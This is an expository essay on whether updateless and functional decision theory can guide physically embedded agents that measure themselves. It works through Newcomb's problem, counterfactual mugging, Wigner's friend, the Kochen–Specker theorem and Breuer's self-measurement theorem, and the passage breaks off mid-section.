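# Can updateless or functional decision theory be applied to physically embedded agents that measure themselves?

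## What are these decision theories, and what is an agent that measures itself?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are theories of rational choice. Under both, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, not just in one body. Most discussion of them concerns thought experiments with reliable predictors or exact duplicates. Actual agents raise a further difficulty because they are physical objects. A person or computer that reasons about the world is part of it, its observations are physical events, and it sometimes has to observe or predict itself. How well the two theories can handle this is a question for decision theory and logic. It is also a question for the foundations of physics, because physicists still disagree about what happens in an observation.

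### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists rank options by expected utility. For each option, they list the possible outcomes, multiply each outcome's utility (a number for how good it would be) by its probability, and add up the results. The probabilities have to depend on the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely.

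Decision theories disagree about what kind of dependence should count, and the standard case for showing this is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that the agent would take only that box, or nothing if it guessed that the agent would take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

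| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory uses conditional probabilities, such as the probability of getting the million given that I take one box. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box.

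Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would cause. The opaque box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice can't change that, so the agent assigns the same probability p to the box being full whichever option it considers. Taking only the opaque box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both. More generally, the agent averages over hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on its acts, weighting each hypothesis by how likely it seems before any act is chosen. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti, 2009) points out that this deliberately ignores any statistical correlation between those hypotheses and the act.

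That looks right in some cases, though it may look perverse in Newcomb's problem. Cavalcanti describes an imaginary world in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene makes people both more likely to smoke and almost certain to develop cancer. The gene is present in 20% of smokers and 2% of nonsmokers. Fred enjoys smoking (worth 1 to him) and dreads cancer (worth −100). Using conditional probabilities, smoking has an expected utility of −19 and abstaining −2, so the evidential theorist advises him to abstain. But Fred either has the gene or lacks it, and in both cases he is better off by 1 if he smokes. Most people agree with the causal theorist that he should smoke. Some evidential theorists reply that Fred can already learn from his craving whatever he could learn from smoking, so smoking is no further bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential theorist who reasons this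 way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A common complaint against causal decision theorists is that they leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000 while one-boxers leave with $1 million. They usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They can accept that it would be rational to train oneself beforehand to be a one-boxer, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. FDT and UDT are attempts to remove this mismatch between the best kind of agent to be and the best thing to do.

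### Choosing the output of a procedure

An agent that follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A good predictor has a model of the agent, and the model's output has to match the agent's for the same reason that two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. So the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it smokes in Fred's situation, since a gene doesn't compute anyone's decision.

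UDT began with a post by the computer scientist Wei Dai. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent will do for every observation it could make. An agent that follows UDT chooses the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, the ones it has before observing anything. When it makes an observation, it takes the action the policy specifies without first updating, which means replacing its earlier probabilities with ones conditional on the observation.

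Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, already put the agent inside the world. Dai modeled the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's own code somewhere within it. The agent has to find every place where its code runs on the present input and choose the output that makes the whole program go best. Any physical process that carries out the agent's decision procedure in this way is an instance of it, and there may be several. The proposal relied on two assumptions that Dai called open problems: a "mathematical intuition" that lets the agent form beliefs about what follows from its code giving one output or another, and a faithful translation of preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. Both problems become pressing once the agent is made of matter.

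### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) examines what changes when an agent is part of its environment. It compares two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. For him, the game is a function that takes button presses as input and returns pictures. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

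Emmy is a robot who lives in the world she is trying to improve. Her action is a fact about that world, not an input she feeds into a function. Since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she didn't take. Her head is also smaller than the world, so she can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. She doesn't have room to learn in the way usually described, where an agent starts with a set of complete possible worlds and crosses off those that its observations rule out.

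Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded. Such agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of stuff as everything else. These properties are connected. For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case the agent no longer acts through a single channel.

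Most formal theory describes agents like Alexei, who is separate from his environment. The best-known idealized learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the worlds it considers. FDT and UDT improve on this in one respect, since they were built for worlds that contain copies and predictors of the agent, but they otherwise have much in common with Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant list as unsolved how to combine UDT, which uses ordinary probability theory, with the uncertainty of an agent that hasn't yet worked out all the consequences of what it knows.

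### Measuring, and measuring oneself

A thermometer placed in soup exchanges heat with it until the reading depends on the soup's temperature. In general, a measurement is an interaction between an instrument and an object that leaves the instrument's pointer correlated with the measured quantity. In *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, an observer may be a human brain or an automatic device, as long as its final state correlates with the data it received.

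Self-measurement is any physical process by which an agent gains information about a system that includes the agent. The term covers three different situations, and conflating them causes much confusion.

**Reading one's own state.** A phone shows the charge left in its battery. It uses that same battery to calculate and display the figure, so the record is part of what it records. This hardly matters for a percentage on a screen, but it matters a great deal if the record is supposed to be complete.

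An agent's prediction of its own behavior can help determine that behavior. For example, a man considering a one-year gym membership may predict from his habits that he won't go, and so decide not to buy one. Agents that follow FDT or UDT are especially exposed to this because they compare the outputs their procedure might give. An agent that knows its own code well enough could find out which output it will give before it has finished comparing them.

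An agent can be inside a system that someone later measures. Suppose a passenger in an elevator stands on bathroom scales and writes down the reading, 70 kilograms. The elevator's load sensor then weighs the whole cabin, including the passenger, the scales and the note. The passenger can try to predict the sensor's reading, and may see it on the display. Weighing the cabin doesn't change the note, so this case is not puzzling. In quantum mechanics, however, an outside measurement can disturb or even erase the record made by the person inside, and then it is not obvious what that person should expect.

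### One spin and two rules

The quantum theory needed to see why fits into a single example, the spin of an electron. Measured along any axis, the spin gives one of two results. Along the vertical axis, call them up and down. There is a state |up⟩ in which the result is sure to be up, and a state |down⟩ in which it is sure to be down. For any two numbers a and b (they may be complex) whose squared sizes add to one, there is also a state

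a|up⟩ + b|down⟩

which physicists call a superposition of the two. The Born rule turns the state into probabilities: a vertical measurement gives up with probability |a|² and down with probability |b|². If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the chances are 36% and 64%.

A superposition is different from a spin that is either up or down but unknown. If a and b both equal 1/√2, measuring the superposition vertically gives "up" half the time, as it would for a spin prepared as up or down by a coin toss. Measured along a suitable horizontal axis, the superposition gives "right" every time, while the coin-tossed spin gives "right" only half the time. The certain result depends on both terms being present together.

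Two rules govern how the state changes. An isolated system undergoes unitary evolution, which is deterministic, reversible and linear. Linearity means that if |up⟩ would develop into one state and |down⟩ into another, then a|up⟩ + b|down⟩ develops into the superposition of those two states, with the same a and b. When someone measures the system, the collapse rule applies instead. After the result "up", the state is |up⟩, whatever it was before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* distinguishes two readings of this rule. If the quantum state represents what somebody knows, collapse is a case of updating, which is the step UDT leaves out. If the state is something physical, collapse is an abrupt physical change.

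The trouble starts when one treats the measuring device as a physical system too, which it surely is. Suppose that it begins with its pointer at "ready", and that it works properly, so that an up spin moves the pointer to "up" and a down spin moves it to "down". Linearity then fixes what happens to the superposition:

(a|up⟩ + b|down⟩) |ready⟩ → a|up⟩|pointer "up"⟩ + b|down⟩|pointer "down"⟩

The spin and pointer are now correlated, as a measurement requires, in what physicists call an entangled state. But this state contains both results, where the collapse rule would leave only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Quantum Theory* quotes the philosopher David Albert, who describes the two rules as "flatly in contradiction with one another". The measurement problem is that the rules conflict and the standard formulations of the theory don't specify exactly which physical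 processes call for the collapse rule.

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined replacing the measuring device with a person. This friend measures a spin in a sealed laboratory and sees a definite result, so applying the collapse rule seems right to the friend. Wigner, outside the laboratory, describes the laboratory and the friend together as one quantum system that evolves unitarily, and in principle he can later measure the whole system, including the friend. In 2018 Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner extended the thought experiment to several observers who reason about one another and reach a contradiction.

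### The question as someone asked it

On LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of the work on UDT has appeared, someone researching how living matter processes information asked how to build a quantum theory of self-measurement that fits updateless or functional decision theory. They argued that physicists mostly formulate quantum mechanics from the standpoint of causal decision theory, as the Kochen–Specker theorem supposedly reveals, and that this standpoint fails when the observer becomes a physical object, as Frauchiger and Renner supposedly proved. The only person to reply said that quantum mechanics has nothing to do with decision theories, and that the project will have to wait until someone resolves the conflict between unitary evolution and measurement.

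The uncontroversial core of quantum mechanics is a method for calculating the probabilities of results, given how someone prepared a system and what they measure. It doesn't include utilities or a rule for choosing between actions, so evidential, causal and functional decision theorists can all accept the same probabilities and still disagree about how to act on them.

If anything, causal decision theory and quantum mechanics are suspected of not getting along. Cavalcanti considers experiments in which two people far apart each measure one of a pair of entangled particles. One chooses a setting A and gets the result a, the other chooses B and gets b. If neither choice can influence the distant result, the probabilities that a causal decision theorist acts on take the form

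P(a, b | A, B) = Σ P(K) P(a | A, K) P(b | B, K)

where the sum runs over hypotheses K about everything beyond the agents' influence. Theories in which hidden local facts fix the chances of each result have exactly this form, and the physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that no such theory reproduces all the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts. So an agent who gives some credence to the wrong causal story, Cavalcanti argues, should bet against quantum mechanics in certain feasible games, however much evidence comes in for it. Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, reach a similar verdict on three out of eight hypotheses about what goes on in such experiments.

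In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017) say they think this is a mistake. They think a causal decision theorist should take every lawlike correlation into account, including correlations between entangled particles that may have no cause, and that the conflict then disappears. The dispute is about what counts as outside an agent's influence, which physics alone doesn't settle. Either way, the post's premise fails, because a theory that may conflict with causal decision theory, and is at best neutral about it, does not presuppose it.

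The Kochen–Specker theorem doesn't support the premise either. It concerns whether measurements reveal values that already existed. Its assumptions include that every measurable quantity of a system has a definite value at all times, and that this value doesn't depend on what else one measures with it (noncontextuality). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Kochen-Specker Theorem*, these assumptions, together with the usual way of matching properties to the mathematics, contradict quantum mechanics for any system whose state space has three or more dimensions. The state space of a single electron spin has two, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

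A later proof by Adán Cabello and colleagues, for four dimensions, uses only counting and doesn't involve choices, causes or rewards. It arranges 18 yes-or-no properties in nine groups of four, and exactly one property in each group must be true. The nine groups must therefore contain nine "yes" entries, an odd number. But every property belongs to two groups, so if each has the same value in both, the number of "yes" entries must be even.

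The reply on LessWrong is also wrong here to describe the theorem as a ban on *local* hidden variables that don't depend on the observer. Bell's theorem assumes locality, whereas Kochen and Specker's argument applies to one system in one place and assumes noncontextuality.

The remaining advice is to wait, and by that standard the wait could be long. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that more than 1,100 researchers answered a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*. They split evenly, 45% to 45%, on whether there is any boundary between the quantum and classical worlds, and only 24% thought their favored interpretation was correct. But of the examples here, only the friend in the sealed laboratory depends on the measurement problem. The phone reading its battery, the man predicting his own gym attendance, and Emmy's difficulty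 about actions she won't take would pose the same problems in a world without quantum mechanics. Even for the friend, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each of the main approaches to the measurement problem has some account of what happens. We can therefore ask what FDT or UDT would recommend under each approach without knowing which is true.

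## How do the two theories choose, and where do observations enter?

Before applying UDT or FDT to an agent that measures itself, we need to state their rules exactly, especially where observations enter. In Dai's original version of UDT, an agent has a decision procedure S and an input X, a bit string encoding all its memories and sensory data. For each candidate output Y, the agent asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X.

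The choice of Y affects every world that runs S on X. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai also counts worlds containing a different program that always gives the same output as S, even if S never runs there.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule as a formula. The expected utility of returning Y on input X is

EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over all possible E. Each E is a complete set of histories, one for every possible world the agent cares about, and U(E) is the utility of having the worlds go that way. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would go that way if the procedure returned Y on input X. M is Dai's "mathematical intuition", and McAllister requires only that its values be probabilities that add up to one for any given X and Y. The agent returns the Y with the highest total. At no point does it cross off the worlds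 that X seems to rule out.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, five months before Dai's post, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it $10,000 if so. The agent knows all this, the coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

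An agent that updates on what it has seen will normally refuse to pay. The coin didn't land tails, so the agent can't win the $10,000 and would only lose $100 by paying. An agent that follows UDT compares paying and refusing across both outcomes of the coin toss. Dai's version is a short computer program in which the agent starts with $100.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
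| Pays when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuses | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is worth $4,950 more in advance, so the agent pays, even though it can see that the coin landed heads.

Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose r is the probability that Omega rewards an agent who would pay, and s is the probability that it rewards one who would refuse. Paying then gains 5,000 × (r − s) − 50 dollars on average, which is positive as long as r exceeds s by more than one percentage point.

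Causal and evidential decision theorists may also wish they were payers, depending on when someone asks them. LessWrong's page *updateless decision theory* goes through the timing, assuming that Omega predicts by copying the agent. Before Omega makes the copy, a causal theorist who can commit to paying will do so, because the commitment affects what the copy does. Once the copy exists, the causal theorist refuses, even if the coin hasn't landed. An evidential theorist who regards the copy's choice as correlated with their own agrees to pay if asked before the coin lands, but refuses after that. Decision theorists call such changes of mind dynamic inconsistency.

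Someone who builds an agent and collects its winnings has an obvious reason to want it to pay. The agent's own reasoning is less obvious, and the same formula fits two accounts of it. The agent might still care about the tails world in proportion to the weight it gave that world at the start. Or it might fully accept that the tails world never happened, and treat the old weights as a fixed standard of right action that no longer describes its beliefs.

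### How an agent can learn without updating

Dai's second example shows that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. The agent is scored with a logarithmic rule, under which stating the true chances gives the best average score. Its input is the list of colors drawn so far.

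After one red ball is drawn, four of the remaining nine are red, so anyone who updates will assign probability 4/9 to the next ball being red. An agent that follows UDT gives the same answer without updating. Its response to the input "red" only affects its score if the first ball is red, so only those drawing orders matter when it compares responses. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) gives the general reason, which is that worlds where the agent has different information usually contribute the same amount to the total whatever it does now, so they don't affect the comparison.

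To put this in symbols, let P(w) be the prior probability of world w. Suppose that what happens in w depends only on the agent's response to the observation it makes there. Then the best response to an observation x is the act a that maximizes

Σ P(w) · U(w, a)

where U(w, a) is the utility of doing a in w and the sum runs over the worlds in which the agent observes x. Dividing this by the total probability of those worlds gives the ordinary expected utility after updating, and dividing by a positive constant can't change which act comes out on top. So the two methods disagree only when the response to one observation makes a difference in worlds where the agent observes something else.

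An agent can measure itself without its choice depending on whether it updates. For example, a phone that dims its screen when its battery is low will do the same thing whether or not it updates on the battery reading. In counterfactual mugging, Omega links the worlds by predicting the agent's response, but an agent can also create this link itself. If it predicts how it would respond to an observation and acts on that prediction, its response matters even in worlds where it never makes the observation.

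### Two copies that must answer differently

Dai's formula compares outputs for one input at a time. In 2010 Dai described a case where this goes wrong. Two copies of an agent are in separate rooms. One receives the input 1 and the other the input 2, and each has to answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies want to maximize the total.

The copy with input 1 asks what would follow if the procedure returned A on input 1. That depends on what the procedure returns on input 2, which this copy hasn't worked out. If it considers A and B equally likely there, each of its own answers has an expected total of $10, and it needs a way to break the tie. The other copy faces the same tie. If the procedure breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing.

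A designer can write the mathematical intuition so that each copy is certain the other will give the opposite answer. The copies then succeed, but only because the designer has solved the problem for them.

Dai solved this in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* by having the agent compare whole policies, of which there are four here.

| Answer to input 1 | Answer to input 2 | Total |
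|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

There is still a tie, but breaking it alphabetically now does no harm. The comparison doesn't use the input, so both copies choose the same policy, A for input 1 and B for input 2, and each then looks up the answer for its own input.

The same fault can appear when only one agent exists. In an example from LessWrong's page, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent treats the simulated choice as independent of its own and thinks that choice will be $20 with probability r. Then asking for $20 is worth 20r and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − r), so the agent asks for $10 whenever r is below one third. An agent that compares policies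 finds that asking for $20 whichever way the coin lands is best.

McAllister calls the improved theory UDT1.1. In the simplest case, where the agent is sure how each world would respond to each policy, the rule is to follow the policy π that maximizes

Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w, where P(w) is the prior probability of w and U(w, π) is the utility of the history that unfolds in w if the agent's procedure follows π everywhere it runs there. McAllister's own formula is more general. It replaces P with a mathematical intuition M(π, E), so that the agent can be uncertain about what its policy would lead to, and it doesn't require a separate utility for each world. After receiving the input x, the agent takes the action π(x).

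### FDT and its graph

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a modification of causal decision theory, so the two formulas are easiest to understand side by side. Given an observation x, the agent picks the act a that maximizes one of these:

Causal decision theory: E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the utility of the outcome, and E[…] is its expected value under the agent's probabilities P. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Judea Pearl's "do" operation sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged.

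A causal decision theorist updates on x and then applies this operation to the physical act. A follower of FDT applies it to a mathematical variable, the output of the FDT procedure given inputs P, G and x. This variable has arrows to the agent's act and to anything else that depends on the same calculation, such as a prediction. The agent's model of the world must therefore refer to the procedure that uses the model. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this self-reference is harmless, because the model can name the output without containing its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that refer to themselves in this way.

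The observation x only determines which variable the agent sets; the agent does not condition on it. A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows the difference. The predictor, who is 99% accurate, puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both boxes full. Fiona, who follows FDT, sees two full boxes. If her procedure returned "take one box" on the input "full", there would be a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled the second box, and a 1% chance that it erred, in which case she would have seen that box empty and taken the $1,000. Her expected payoff would be $990,010. If her procedure returned "take both", she would have a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected payoff of $11,000. So she takes only the second box, even though she can see the $1,000 in the first.

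Yudkowsky and Soares make a slip here. They include "Obs = full" in the formula for the quantity that Fiona maximizes, as in the causal formula, but then calculate without it. If she did condition on seeing a full box, she would take both boxes, because that would be worth $1,001,000 and taking one would be worth $1,000,000.

As written, the FDT formula sets the output for one input at a time, as Dai's first rule does, so it has the same trouble with two copies. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies. With that change, UDT and FDT lead to much the same choices. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory.

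The remaining disagreement is about how to evaluate "if the procedure returned a". FDT does it by surgery on a graph. According to a remark by Soares on LessWrong's page, Dai prefers conditioning, as an evidential theorist does, with probabilities that reflect the agent's uncertainty about logic. Whoever draws the graph can leave out a merely statistical correlation, such as the one between Fred's gene and his smoking, whereas conditioning keeps it unless something else the agent knows accounts for it.

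### From a physical event to an input

In both theories, an observation is an input to a function, and it only selects one entry from a policy or one variable in a graph.

This is an advantage because an input can make sense even when the situation it describes doesn't. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if she predicts that they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. If the driver never makes mistakes, a person who wouldn't pay can't reach the city, so asking what they would do there means asking about an impossible situation. But we can still ask what their decision procedure returns on the input that represents being in the city. Similarly, after the coin lands tails, Omega can run the agent's procedure on the input "heads".

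The drawback is that both theories begin after the observation. Suppose a robot looks at Omega's coin. Light from the coin reaches a sensor, the sensor changes some charges in a memory chip, and the robot's program treats the pattern of charges as the word "heads". UDT and FDT start with that word and don't specify which physical events count as receiving it.

The omitted steps hardly matter for a coin, since nobody disputes what it takes to record the result, but they cause the difficulties for an agent that measures itself. Making the record may change the state it is meant to describe, and the agent may not have room to store the record. Physicists don't even agree that there is a single record in Wigner's sealed laboratory, since the quantum state assigned from outside contains both results. A policy of doing one thing on seeing "up" and another on seeing "down" has no definite meaning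 for Wigner's friend until we know what physically counts as receiving the input "up".

### What the theories need from their users

Applying either theory requires a prior over possible worlds, a way to find the agent's instances in each world, and a set of logical counterfactuals. Logical counterfactuals are statements about what would follow if a computation gave an output that it doesn't actually give.

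The prior matters more for an agent that follows UDT than for one that updates. In counterfactual mugging, paying is best if the prior probability of tails is above 1/101, and seeing the coin land heads doesn't change that. If an ordinary learner starts with a bad prior, enough evidence may correct it. An agent that follows UDT also behaves as though it has learned from the evidence, as it does with the urn, except where its response to one observation affects worlds in which it observes another. In those cases it always uses its original weights, however much evidence it sees. Dai's default prior covers every mathematical structure, on the grounds that we can't rule out that they all exist. It is unclear which mathematical truths the prior should already include, and this problem becomes severe for agents that keep learning.

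In Dai's examples, each world is a program, so the agent can find the instances of S by looking for the lines that call it. A universe made of particles has no such lines, and people disagree about which physical processes should count as instances. The decision can depend on which ones do. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who is considering having children and knows that it would make their life miserable. They believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", they would probably not exist, and they value existing even in misery. So, following FDT, they have children and are miserable, whereas a causal decision theorist would have stayed childless and been happier. The argument only works if father and child were computing the same function on the same input.

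Logical counterfactuals are the least developed of these ingredients. If Fiona's procedure returns "take one box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity. Supposing that it returns "take both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor has a model of the function the agent actually uses. The agent would have to imagine that model behaving like the other function, which is the same impossible supposition. They therefore require the user to provide the graph, and say that learning how to construct one may be the largest open problem for FDT.

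Schwarz doubts that it can be solved in this form. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The probabilities would stop making sense too, because the agent would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear what else might change if we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, such as whether it would still give its usual answers to others. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which involves no impossibility.

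Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that people already reason sensibly about logically impossible suppositions. Mathematicians discuss what would follow from a conjecture before anyone has settled it, although a false conjecture is just as impossible as a false sum. This is reassuring for an agent that doesn't yet know its own output, but less so for one that can read its own code and might prove what it will do.

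### The bomb

Even if someone supplied all of this, many philosophers would still reject UDT and FDT, because both can require an agent to disregard what it observes. The philosopher Will MacAskill devised the best-known example. You must take one of two boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, and you will burn to death if you take that box. The right box is safe but costs a small fee, say $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right box. If it had predicted that you would take the left box, it would have left that box empty. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't set an example or affect your reputation.

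Judged before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box even if it contains a bomb saves $100 almost every time and kills you with probability 10⁻²⁴. It is the better policy unless you consider death more than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. So if your values are at all ordinary in this respect, UDT and FDT recommend taking the left box even when it contains the bomb and you will burn to death.

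Schwarz makes the same complaint about a less extreme case. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and will never face blackmail again. FDT recommends refusing, since people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because the person is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits, though, that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

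Defenders answer that the story describes only the one unlucky agent in a trillion trillion, while all the others followed the same policy and kept their $100. That is true, but the person looking at the bomb knows they are the unlucky one.

In MacAskill's original version, the predictor works by simulating you. Someone who sees the bomb might then be the simulation, in which case choosing left would keep the real box empty, so even an agent that updates might take the left box. But this argument depends on the simulation having a point of view, and it doesn't apply if the predictor uses some other method.

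A third defense appeals to consistency. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Fiona's choice between transparent boxes has the same structure as the hitchhiker's choice in the city. In each case, an agent has already benefited from a prediction and can end up $1,000 richer by acting against it. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time, the expected cost is $10,990 for someone who pays and $990,000 for someone who doesn't. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about such cases depend too much on framing to be trusted. If so, the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay is also weak evidence.

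The positive case for the two theories rests on how well their agents do. In the transparent Newcomb problem, causal and evidential theorists would bind themselves in advance to take only one box if they could, and an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the boxes contain. An agent that already acts as it would have bound itself to act needs neither the commitment nor the blindfold. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, see no defect in having to bind oneself.

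In one case, even causal theorists agree that the evidential theorist misuses an observation. A trustworthy predictor knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. It sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying means that you have no termites, so an evidential theorist pays. But a policy of paying doesn't affect whether you have termites, and it costs you $1,000 whenever the house has none. This is a good argument for evidential theorists to evaluate policies, but it doesn't give causal theorists a reason to stop updating, since they refuse to pay anyway.

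Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among people who are already facing a blackmailer or two full boxes, those who follow causal decision theory do better. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count which situations people get into. Someone could also set out to punish them for using FDT, in which case an engineer would be wise to build an agent that doesn't use it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that last case as unfair because it penalizes how someone decides rather than what they decide. Schwarz proposes changing what agents want instead. A causal decision theorist proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will choose other targets.

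### One question or two

UDT and causal decision theory may not conflict, if UDT identifies the best policy and causal decision theory identifies the best act for someone already in the situation. This reconciliation assumes that a decision problem is a single moment of choice. According to a 2026 defense of UDT, the reconciliation fails because a decision problem is a set-up into which one can put any decision procedure and see what results.

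Some decision problems have a fault that can be seen only by looking at the whole set-up, not at any single moment. If everyone followed causal decision theory, everyone who enjoys smoking would smoke, with or without Fred's gene, and smoking would no longer be evidence of the gene. A problem that applies the usual statistics to a population of causal theorists therefore gives them false beliefs about themselves. The transparent boxes problem doesn't have this fault, since an agent following any procedure can face the predictor and form accurate beliefs about it. If we treat problems as set-ups, we judge every procedure by its average result, and the one that follows the best policy can't do worse than the others. The argument also holds that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so it is a mistake to advise the hitchhiker in the city to break the promise that the hitchhiker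 in the desert depended on, as if the two were rivals.

This shifts the dispute more than it settles it, because MacAskill's reader is asking what to do about the bomb and may not care about the average. Much also depends on what counts as accurate belief. If the agent's beliefs must be accurate even inside a predictor's simulation, an agent who sees a full box there must allow for being simulated. Under that stricter standard, agents that update can also solve many of the cases that motivated UDT. UDT's success depends on having the right prior, which the set-up doesn't include, whereas a causal or evidential theorist needs only present beliefs (and, for the causal theorist, a view about what causes what).

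Another proposal from 2026 gives up the claim that taking the left box is rational and treats it as loyalty to an earlier self. Everyone agrees that committing in advance can be beneficial. So one makes a single commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and from then on acts much as FDT recommends. The person facing the bomb is keeping a commitment made by an earlier self who accepted a tiny risk, and doesn't have to believe that they can change the past.

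The advice is just as deadly, and one still needs counterfactuals to work out which commitments would have been good. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment when facing a live bomb is a psychological question. A physical agent also has to store its commitment somewhere. An outside measurement of the friend's laboratory can erase the agent's memory, and the commitment may be lost with it. An agent that follows UDT doesn't need to remember having promised anything, but its prior and its procedure must survive so that it can work out the same policy again.

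## Can part of a physical system measure the state of the whole?

An agent can respond differently to two inputs only if its internal state differs between them. An embedded agent's internal state is part of the world it observes, so a record of the world's present state would have to include the record itself. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer 1995) proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, so no such record can be complete.

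### Breuer's theorem

Let s be a state of the whole system, and let R(s) be the state the observer is in when the whole is in s. R stands for restriction, because it keeps only the description of the observer. The observer could be a person, an instrument or a single memory cell.

After a measurement, the observer's state carries information about the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2002), Breuer represents this with a map I from sets of observer states to sets of states of the whole. For a set X of observer states, I(X) is the set of all states of the whole compatible with the observer ending up in a state in X. To distinguish two states of the whole, s and t, the observer needs a set X for which I(X) contains s but not t, and a set Y for which I(Y) contains t but not s.

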